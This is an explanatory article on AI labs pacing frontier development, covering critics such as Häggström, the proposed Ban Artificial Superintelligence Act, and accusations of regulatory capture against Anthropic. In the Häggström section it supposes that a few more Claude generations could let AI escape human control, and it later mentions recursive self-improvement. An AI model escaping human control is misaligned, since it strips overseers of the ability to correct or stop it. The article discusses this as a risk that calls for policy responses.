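The companies also have no agreed way to compare their models. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Without reliable comparisons, a company can't tell whether a rival is really pacing. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress can tempt both companies to break away.

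### Critics who want more

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that Anthropic's steps are far too small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape human control. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay the disaster by 84 days in total. He compares Amodei to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

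Even 84 days may overestimate the delay, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If each new model would have doubled the speed of research, the total delay would be 42 days. Six of the proposed 90-day legal waits would add up to almost a year and a half by Häggström's method.

Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors have to do the same. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei would deny that he is on such a course. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a four-team race, one team's restraint barely reduced the risk, but the model leaves out the effect on public opinion. Häggström wants companies to stop and raise awareness, and a leading developer that shut down its research out of fear would probably get more attention than any essay.

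Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until the United States had comprehensive regulations. The law would bind every American company but not Chinese ones.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Only the first of these claims is about what people are able to do. If he would not want a full pause even if every rival joined, Anthropic's decision to continue is not evidence that competition makes a pause impossible.

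Others doubt that the proposed law would work. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said it would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. Regulators who reviewed models one at a time might therefore officially approve dangerous ones.

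### Critics who suspect self-interest

Some critics think the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Large companies can usually afford audits and paperwork more easily than small ones, so they may gain from strict rules even if the rules also make AI safer.

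Parts of Amodei's proposal do not fit this accusation well. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they have followed the regulations. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more legal risk. Mowshowitz, who considers the company's safety standards badly inadequate, strongly agrees with him on both.

Anthropic's lobbying fits the accusation better. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft from October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it.

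The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and many distrust the industry. This is reassuring about proposals the public can read, but the public learned about the October draft only because of the leak.

Bullock suggests a good test of Anthropic's intentions. Somebody should write the strong federal bill Amodei describes, and Anthropic should then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Because the law would also bind OpenAI and Google, Anthropic could not object that it would be slowing down alone.
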